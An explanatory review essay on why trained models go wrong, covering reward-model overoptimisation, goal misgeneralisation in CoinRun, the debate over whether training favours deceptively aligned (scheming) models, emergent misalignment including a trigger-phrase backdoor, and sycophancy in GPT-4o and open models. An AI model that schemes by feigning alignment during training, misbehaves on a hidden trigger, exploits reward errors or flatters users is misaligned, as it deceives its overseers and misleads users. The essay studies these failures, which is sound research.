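Training loss can fall even when these problems are present. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) created a harmful feedback loop in an image classifier. For a random half of the images in one class, they replaced the label with the wrong class the model rated most likely. Training loss rose briefly, then fell as usual, but accuracy on that class ended between 23% and 50% on average, depending on how long the loop ran. Because they designed the loop to cause errors, the experiment shows only that ordinary training can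 settle on them, not that natural feedback often leads to this.

### Optimising a learned score

A model can also be trained on scores that a second model gives its outputs. The score is a proxy for what the developers value, and Goodhart's law holds that a proxy becomes less reliable once someone optimises it. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of AI safety, asked whether gradient descent makes this worse than random search does. He proposed taking points from each method with the same proxy score and comparing their true values.

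In a small experiment, Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen defined the true value with a network that had three hidden layers of ten units and was trained on random data. They trained a second network of the same design on 50 example points to predict the true value, and used its predictions as the proxy. They then drew a million random points and optimized them with 50 gradient steps on the proxy. On average over ten repetitions, the optimized points had lower true values than random points with the same proxy scores.

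The slopes may explain this. The proxy U is the sum of the true value V and an error W. In a simple example, V and W depend on different inputs and have the same spread, but V has a slope of 1 and W has a slope of 3. A gradient step moves each input in proportion to its slope, so when V rises by 1, W rises by 9. A point that climbs from zero to a proxy score of 10 therefore has a true value of about 1. Among random points with a score of 10, the average true value is 5, because V and W contribute equally.

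When Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen trained the proxy to match the true function's gradients at the 50 points instead of its values, the result reversed, and gradient search did better than random search. Developers usually cannot train a proxy this way because they do not know the gradient of human judgement. The experiment was also tiny, and it compared points only at equal scores. Gradient search reaches higher scores than random search, so its best points may be better even when it does worse at equal scores.

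Language-model developers face this problem with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its ratings. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the small reward model's score kept rising, but the large one's score rose and then fell.

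They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original distribution. If the best of n responses is chosen, the true score follows approximately

d·(α − β·d),

and with reinforcement learning it follows

d·(α − β·log d).

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of n responses reaches its maximum true score of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. Choosing from more responses would lower the true score.

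Best-of-n selection does not change any weights, so errors in the reward model are enough to cause overoptimisation without gradient descent on the language model. Larger reward models and more comparison data reduced the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports similar declines with methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. He and colleagues also report results for rewards that a model computes from its own outputs.

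Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. If human raters favour flattering answers, for example, every reward model trained on their ratings is likely to favour them too. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that such ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models in an ensemble sometimes made similar mistakes, which the language model exploited. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

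Maier and colleagues argue that developers should limit optimisation on principle, because they cannot know in advance how much is too much. Their premise fits the experiments, where performance peaked at different points for different rewards and datasets. But Shafayat and colleagues used a small set of true answers to find the peak during training, so a limit set in advance is most useful where nobody can check the answers.

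## Whether training favours unintended goals

A reward does not fully determine the goal that a model learns, because two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation earn the same reward. The implicit bias of training influences which one the model pursues. AI safety researchers care about this because a capable system that pursues the wrong goal could do more harm than one that simply fails.

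Evan Hubinger illustrates the problem in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with an example he credits to Ajeya Cotra. A classifier learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data, so the classifier could do either when the colours are swapped. According to Hubinger, gradient descent always finds the colour rule.

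In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) measured a similar preference. They trained an agent, a network that chooses actions in a video game, to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem.

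### The agent that ignored the coin

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

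The behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random seeds, so it is part of the average error. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level found coins anywhere. Agents that learned to collect cheese in the top right corner of a maze were harder to correct. They kept using the location until the cheese varied within quite a large region around the corner.

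The proxy goal that an agent pursues in place of the intended one need not be simpler in any obvious sense. In another maze, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When this ratio was reversed, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned this goal partly because chances to collect keys came up more often than rewards did.

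They also found that the agent had no single wrong goal, because its two components had learned different proxies from the same experience. One component, the actor, chooses the actions, and the other, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the actor moved through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it.

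Langosco and colleagues distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence by testing whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, while a path on which the agent got stuck had a probability of about 7%. The method becomes impractical in large environments. It also classifies behaviour without revealing how the network produces it, so the experiments do not show that any agent represented a goal internally and searched for ways to achieve it.

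These experiments also do not isolate the optimiser's effect, because all the video-game agents learned by the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and Langosco and colleagues varied the levels much more than the training method. The results establish that a systematic preference exists and that the training data can override it.

### Why simplicity might favour deception

Developers can fix the CoinRun failure by moving the coin. Hubinger argues that if they removed every such ambiguity, so that a model had to fully understand the intended goal to do well, training would favour deceptive alignment, also called scheming. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only because this helps it achieve some other goal later.

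He compares three kinds of model that would behave identically in training. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal and works out that it should cooperate for now. Since all three would behave the same, which kind training produces depends on its biases.

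Researchers understand those biases poorly, so Hubinger makes the argument under each of two accounts of them that he finds plausible. With low path dependence, similar training runs all end at essentially the same simple solution. His evidence for this includes the agreement Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. With high path dependence, the result depends on what a model happens to learn first. As evidence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. He leans slightly towards low path dependence, under which an unintended goal would be mostly average error. Under high path dependence, the goal could vary from run to run.

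The low-path-dependence version measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to describe what a network does. Hubinger imagines a model as a description of the world, a method of planning and a goal. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned models need much the same description and method, so they differ mainly in the length of the goal. An internally aligned model's goal must include everything its developers want, and a corrigibly aligned model's goal must include an exact reference to what they want. A deceptively aligned model can have any long-term goal, including a very short one such as collecting gold coins.

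A closely related version of the argument counts the possible goals. Very many goals would lead a model to cooperate during training, but only a few of them are what developers intended. If every extra bit of code halves a model's probability, a deceptive model whose code is 10 bits shorter than the intended model's is 1,024 times as likely. Hubinger does not know how large the difference in length is. He thinks developers might overcome a difference of 10 bits fairly easily, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

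A preference for fast computation would count against deceptive models, because a deceptive model needs extra computation to work out that cooperating now serves its later goal. Hubinger doubts that this preference would help much, because it seems to make models generalise worse. He points to translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest ones that fitted the training data did worst on new text. This is weak evidence about deception, since a network's size is only a rough guide to how many steps of reasoning it carries out.

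Joe Carlsmith reviews these arguments in *Scheming AIs* (2023) and gives speed more weight. He thinks the extra reasoning that deception requires probably matters more than the code saved by a simpler goal. If, as Hubinger assumes, each model already contains a description of what its developers want, an aligned model may need only a short reference to it, so the saving could be small.

In the high-path-dependence version, the order of learning matters. A model first learns proxies, such as moving right, while it also learns about the world. Once a proxy agrees with the intended goal in 99% of training situations, only the remaining 1% provide a training signal to improve it, so progress slows. Meanwhile, the model may learn that it is in training and what its developers want. Hubinger argues that gradient descent can then improve performance most easily by turning the existing proxies into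 long-term goals. The model would cooperate during training to achieve those goals later. Because it would already perform as well as its understanding allowed, gradient descent would no longer push its goals to change.

This version depends on a sequence of events that nobody has observed in full. It also requires that a small change to the weights produce long-term planning and that each intermediate step lower the loss. Hubinger calls the talk a simplified story and expects real models to be a mixture of the three kinds. He also guesses that pretraining alone will not produce deception, because predicting text is a relatively simple goal.

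### Whether counting goals proves too much

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that counting arguments would also predict that neural networks never generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, so by this reasoning training should almost always find one that fails.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers, so if every function that fits the 992 problems were equally likely, the network would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 attempts. In fact, the network generalised. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat all possibilities as equally likely just because nobody knows which is favoured, and they put the probability that scheming arises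 spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Hubinger and others replied that we should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Suppose all 100-bit programs are equally likely. A rule that takes 40 bits to write leaves 60 bits free, so 2^60 programs compute it. A memorised table that takes 90 bits leaves 10 free, so 2^10 programs compute it. The rule is then about 10^15 times as likely, and counting predicts generalisation. This is the same idea as the bias of the parameter-function map towards simple functions.

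The reply keeps the argument from being absurd, but the number of unintended goals is no longer enough to support it. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay asks what counting adds if simplicity decides the weights. The argument now requires an estimate of how much of the weight space leads to each kind of goal, and Hubinger has acknowledged that researchers do not understand that space well enough to count over it.

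Carlsmith defends a weaker version, which he admits is "not especially principled". He argues that many routes lead to scheming, so without evidence about what training favours, scheming deserves substantial probability. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, where a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. The city also has many more cinemas than golf courses, but learning that Bob recently played golf should not change that guess much. Similarly, the absence of overfitting in networks would count against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming.

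One commenter points out that in CoinRun, astronomically many strategies would have fitted the few levels with a misplaced coin and still failed elsewhere, yet agents trained on those levels learned to go for the coin. This is good evidence against the claim that training nearly always finds a wrong goal because there are so many wrong goals. Another commenter replies that the result has little bearing on scheming, since CoinRun agents cannot reason about their own training. For a model that can, almost any long-term goal would be compatible with behaving perfectly in training, and moving the coin would not rule any of them out.

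*counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, restates the objection with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if "random" means choosing two points on the circumference, 1/2 if it means choosing a point along a radius, and 1/4 if it means choosing the chord's midpoint anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, the proportion of goals that are dangerous depends on how one describes the space of goals.

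A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any description. The post's author replied with an analogy. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs without difficulty. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the further it is from how developers actually train models. This seems right, because counting can show that a wrong goal is possible, but the goal's probability depends on the selection process.

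Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of networks are evidence against scheming. Networks prefer low-frequency functions, whose outputs change slowly with the input, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices that it could get away with misbehaving. They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. This second argument is weaker for models that reason step by step in text, because they can spread a long chain over many passes through the network.

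The first point depends on translating a bias towards simple functions into a bias towards particular goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. Quintin Pope notes in his own review of research on SGD's biases that ranking functions by frequency is easy, but using the same mathematics to describe a bias towards values or deception is very hard. This is a problem for both sides, because Hubinger measures simplicity by code length and Belrose and Pope measure it by frequency, and neither measure has an established connection with the goals of a trained model.

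Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network would have a separate place for its goal. They think a network learns habits that apply in different situations, and that a "goal" is a summary of the resulting behaviour. The mismatch between actor and critic in CoinRun fits this view. But habits can also generalise badly, so their view weakens the case for scheming more than the case for ordinary goal misgeneralisation.

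### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence of which solution training favours. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as open questions about humans and AI. The original model gave none. The paper calls this spread from a narrow bad behaviour to a broad one emergent misalignment.

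A model can fit such training data in at least two ways, by learning only to write insecure code or by learning to be malicious in general. No example in the data distinguished the two, just as the original CoinRun levels always put the coin at the end. When Betley and colleagues changed the prompts so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the broad effect disappeared, although the code was the same. What the model learned therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

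Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), using models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The general solution, which changed behaviour on those subjects too, was more efficient, meaning that it achieved a lower loss for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, because random disturbances to the weights raised its loss less.

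These two properties resemble the small norms and flat minima that theories of gradient descent predict. The comparison is therefore some of the best evidence that implicit bias can favour a broad unintended trait over the narrow behaviour in the data. However, the general solution is probably efficient because of pretraining. A model that has learned to represent malicious characters from ordinary text can become malicious with a small change, whereas limiting the malice to medicine takes a larger one. The preference may therefore come from the pretraining data as much as from the optimiser. Repeating the fine-tuning from the same pretrained model with SGD, Adam and Muon would help to separate their effects.

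The results do not test Hubinger's main claim. The fine-tuned models had learned from bad examples and showed their misalignment openly in answers to simple questions, while a deceptively aligned model would learn from good examples and answer such questions well. A variant by Betley and colleagues comes closer to testing the claim. They included insecure code only in examples with a particular trigger phrase, and the model gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present. So a preference for low frequencies does not prevent a network from changing its behaviour sharply in response to a small cue. But the training data directly rewarded that switch, and the experiment does not show whether training would produce one without that reward.

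## Misconceptions in deployed systems and their causes

The cause of an error is harder to find in a deployed system than in an experiment. Developers train these systems in several stages, often on data they do not publish, so outsiders usually can't repeat the training with a different optimiser. But researchers can compare models, training stages and prompts, and can often tell from these comparisons whether the data, the objective or the way people use a system contributes to an error.

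### Repeating common falsehoods

Some false answers are common in the text that language models learn from. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these imitative falsehoods. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Predicting this well-known superstition can lower a model's training loss. GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. It made that error because it had failed to learn multiplication, so the error is not an imitative falsehood. A model that fits its training text better should make fewer multiplication errors but repeat more superstitions.

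Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model they tested was the largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each family of models, the largest was generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

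The smaller models scored higher on truthfulness partly because their answers contained little information. An irrelevant but true statement counted as truthful. For example, the smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror." The best model gave answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person.

The choice of questions might also have put large models at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues produced 437 of the 817 questions by testing drafts on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. But the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used for this filtering, showed the same trend. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and on these versions larger models were more truthful. The larger models' errors on the original questions therefore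 probably came from the misconceptions rather than the form of the questions.

These errors come mainly from the data and the objective, but the way a model generates answers can make them more frequent. In the main tests, the models always chose the most probable next word. If 60% of the texts on a subject repeat a superstition and 40% correct it, a perfect model of those texts gives the superstition a probability of 0.6. A model that always chooses the more probable answer will then repeat the superstition 100% of the time, just as the most accurate forecaster in the earlier example predicted rain every day.

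The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Models released soon afterwards did better, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web, but they still scored far below humans. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and may be in its training data.

### Overgeneralised summaries

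More recent evaluations test models on tasks that people actually give them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. It counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked to summarise these abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one.

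Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were more likely to contain generalised conclusions (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If half of the experts' summaries contained a generalised conclusion, this ratio would mean that about 83% of the models' summaries did. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

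This measures how closely a summary follows its source, not whether the summary is true. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" can count as overgeneralising even if the broader claim is true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified.

The cause of this overgeneralisation is less clear than that of imitative falsehoods. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier research showing that scientists and science reporters often overgeneralise too, so models could have learned the habit from their training text. But this would not explain why models differ so much. Compared with the original abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about 2.6 times as high in Llama 2 70B's summaries and 39 times as high in those of the newer Llama 3.3 70B. Summaries from three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The two Llama models have the same developer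 and size, so the difference between them probably comes from changes in training data or objectives. For example, human raters may prefer simple, confident summaries, but this comparison can't test that.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. Researchers have often attributed it to training on human preferences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which people chose between two responses. It described each pair by 23 features and used logistic regression to predict which response people preferred. The predictions were correct for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as those of a preference model with 52 billion weights. All else being equal, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs.

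Agreeing with the user is sometimes right, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The difference was 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

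The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. In HH-RLHF, the difference was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. In Chatbot Arena, however, the difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was 23.4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a data set can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. Agreement would then be a spurious feature, like the background of a photograph when a model uses it to classify the bird.

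A weak preference in the data can also have a large effect on a model. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the HH-RLHF comparisons. Suppose a reward model learns that agreeing beats disagreeing 60% of the time (odds of 1.5). With the same penalty of strength β as in self-training on majority votes, the best update multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 98% of the time. How sycophantic a model becomes therefore depends on β as well as on the preference data.

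In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The account is therefore evidence that the training objective contributed to the sycophancy, but it doesn't separate the objective's effect from that of the other changes.

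OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good but did not specifically track sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. The trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the new reward also encouraged. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues as finding that sycophantic responses increase users' trust in a model and their preference for it.

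*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual explanation by measuring sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before training it on preferences. Three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, adopted the user's stated opinion, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives the scores in percent, where higher means more sycophantic.

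| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Gives up correct answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Gives up correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Adopts opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
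| Adopts opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Adopts opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Protects self-image | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protects self-image | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning had larger effects, making the models adopt users' opinions and protect users' self-image more often but give up correct answers less often. The largest increase in any later stage came during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which usually gets little blame for sycophancy. OLMo 3 adopted users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this stage.

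This is good evidence that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy in these three models. Human preferences could still contribute indirectly, because developers often take the example answers for supervised fine-tuning from existing models. If those models had already learned from human preferences, the new model could learn sycophancy by imitating them. The three models are also small, and their preference data may differ from the ratings that OpenAI used.

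How a model is used also affects its errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement and sent them to 14 models, with and without information about the user. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also increased it, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. Each model's weights were the same in every condition, so the increase came from the context.

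### A feedback loop between people and a network

People can also learn a bias from a network that learned it from other people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier, but the participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

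Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional network on these 5,000 answers. On new sets of faces, again half sad and half happy, the network's output was "more sad" 65.33% of the time. The network had amplified the bias from 3 percentage points to 15. A network with a different architecture gave similar results.

They suspected that noise in the participants' answers caused the amplification, since the participants were right only 63% of the time. To test this, they trained the network on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", and its bias was exactly 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time, which was the most accurate policy, as in the rain example. The amplification therefore came from noisy data and an objective that rewards accuracy, and does not require any special implicit bias in the optimiser.

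Another 50 people first judged faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer 32.72% of the time. Their initial answers, given before they saw the network's, also became more biased. These were "more sad" 50.72% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.44% in the last, averaging 56.3%.

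Human partners did not have this effect. Glickman and Sharot had a separate group study the original participants' answers before judging new faces, much as the network had. This group answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the original participants' 53.08%. Another group then saw these answers in place of the network's. When they disagreed with an answer they were shown, they changed their own only 11.27% of the time. Their bias did not grow significantly, with "more sad" answers going from 50.6% before the interaction to 51.45% during it.

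Both the network's answers and people's beliefs about their partner contributed to the difference. When participants saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, their share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.28% in the last. When they saw human answers but believed they came from an AI system, it rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both increases were smaller than the increase among participants who saw the network's answers and knew they came from an AI system.

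In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They overestimated it by 0.62 points on average when working alone, and by 2.66 points when working with a simple algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high. Participants thought this algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the two had equally strong effects.

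The effect also appeared with images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. Participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32.36% of the time before seeing such images and 38.20% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

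These experiments show each step of a feedback loop, but not that the bias keeps growing as the loop repeats. Showing that would require training a second network on the answers of people who had learned from the first. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect on people lasts.

### Apparent amplification in an image generator

Before blaming training for a skew like the one towards white men, one has to compare a model's outputs with the right part of its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for Stable Diffusion and 62 occupations. They took the percentage of women in the generated images, G, and in the training images, T, and measured amplification as

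|G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average across all occupations was 12.57 points.

The prompts had the form "A photo of the face of an engineer" and never mentioned gender, but more than half of the training captions did, especially when the person's gender was unusual for the job. For example, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The images whose captions didn't mention gender were therefore more skewed than the training images as a whole. Only 10% of the engineers in those images were women, the same share as in the generated images.

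When Seshadri and colleagues left out the captions that mentioned gender, the average amplification fell from 12.57 to 8.66 points. Choosing the training captions closest in wording to the prompts reduced it to 6.76, and combining the two methods reduced it to 4.35. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification was 0.68 points. Many of those captions specify the gender, so this figure partly reflects how well the model follows instructions. For captions that did not specify it, amplification was 2.05 points.

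Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from a mismatch between the training captions and the way people wrote prompts. Some remained, but its cause is unclear. Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with a separate model, CLIP, whose training data are not public. The wording of a prompt also matters a great deal. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women.

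Glickman and Sharot compared the 85% share of white men in the generated images of financial managers with workforce statistics, not with the training images. The comparison shows that the image generator misrepresents the profession, but not that training made the skew in its data worse.

### What has reduced these errors

Changing how people use a model is the quickest remedy, but it does not always improve the answers. Prompts that encouraged truthfulness made GPT-3's answers to TruthfulQA questions more truthful, but did not significantly change the share that were both true and informative. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies made their research summaries worse, nearly doubling the odds of a generalised conclusion.

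Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, worked better. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. This may be because a summary contains many claims, and one generalised claim was enough to count against it. If a model has a 10% chance of overstating each of ten claims, 65% of its summaries will contain an overstatement. If it always chose its most likely wording, it would overstate none of them, but it would always overstate a claim that it overstates 60% of the time at a higher temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore removes occasional errors but makes frequent ones constant, much as majority voting does. Many users can't lower the temperature because chat interfaces often don't let them set it.

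OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It said this was a way to reduce much of the harm quickly. It then restored the earlier version of the model, which reversed the change in the training objective along with the rest of the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised changes to the core training techniques. The company has since committed to testing for sycophancy before launches, which addresses its failure to notice the problem but not what caused the sycophancy.

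When Glickman and Sharot trained the face-judging network on labels based on the faces' actual expressions, it was 96% accurate and its bias fell from 15 percentage points to 1. Accurate systems can also improve people's own judgement. In the moving-dots experiment, participants' average absolute error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points while they worked with the accurate algorithm, even though they gave their estimates before seeing its answer.

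To reduce sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing preference data so that they do not reward agreement where a correction is needed. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should start earlier, with the pretraining text and the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. In their results, supervised fine-tuning made all three models less likely to give up correct answers but more likely to adopt users' opinions, which suggests caution about any single fix. For image generators, Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use. This would address the mismatch between training and use but would not make the training images more balanced.
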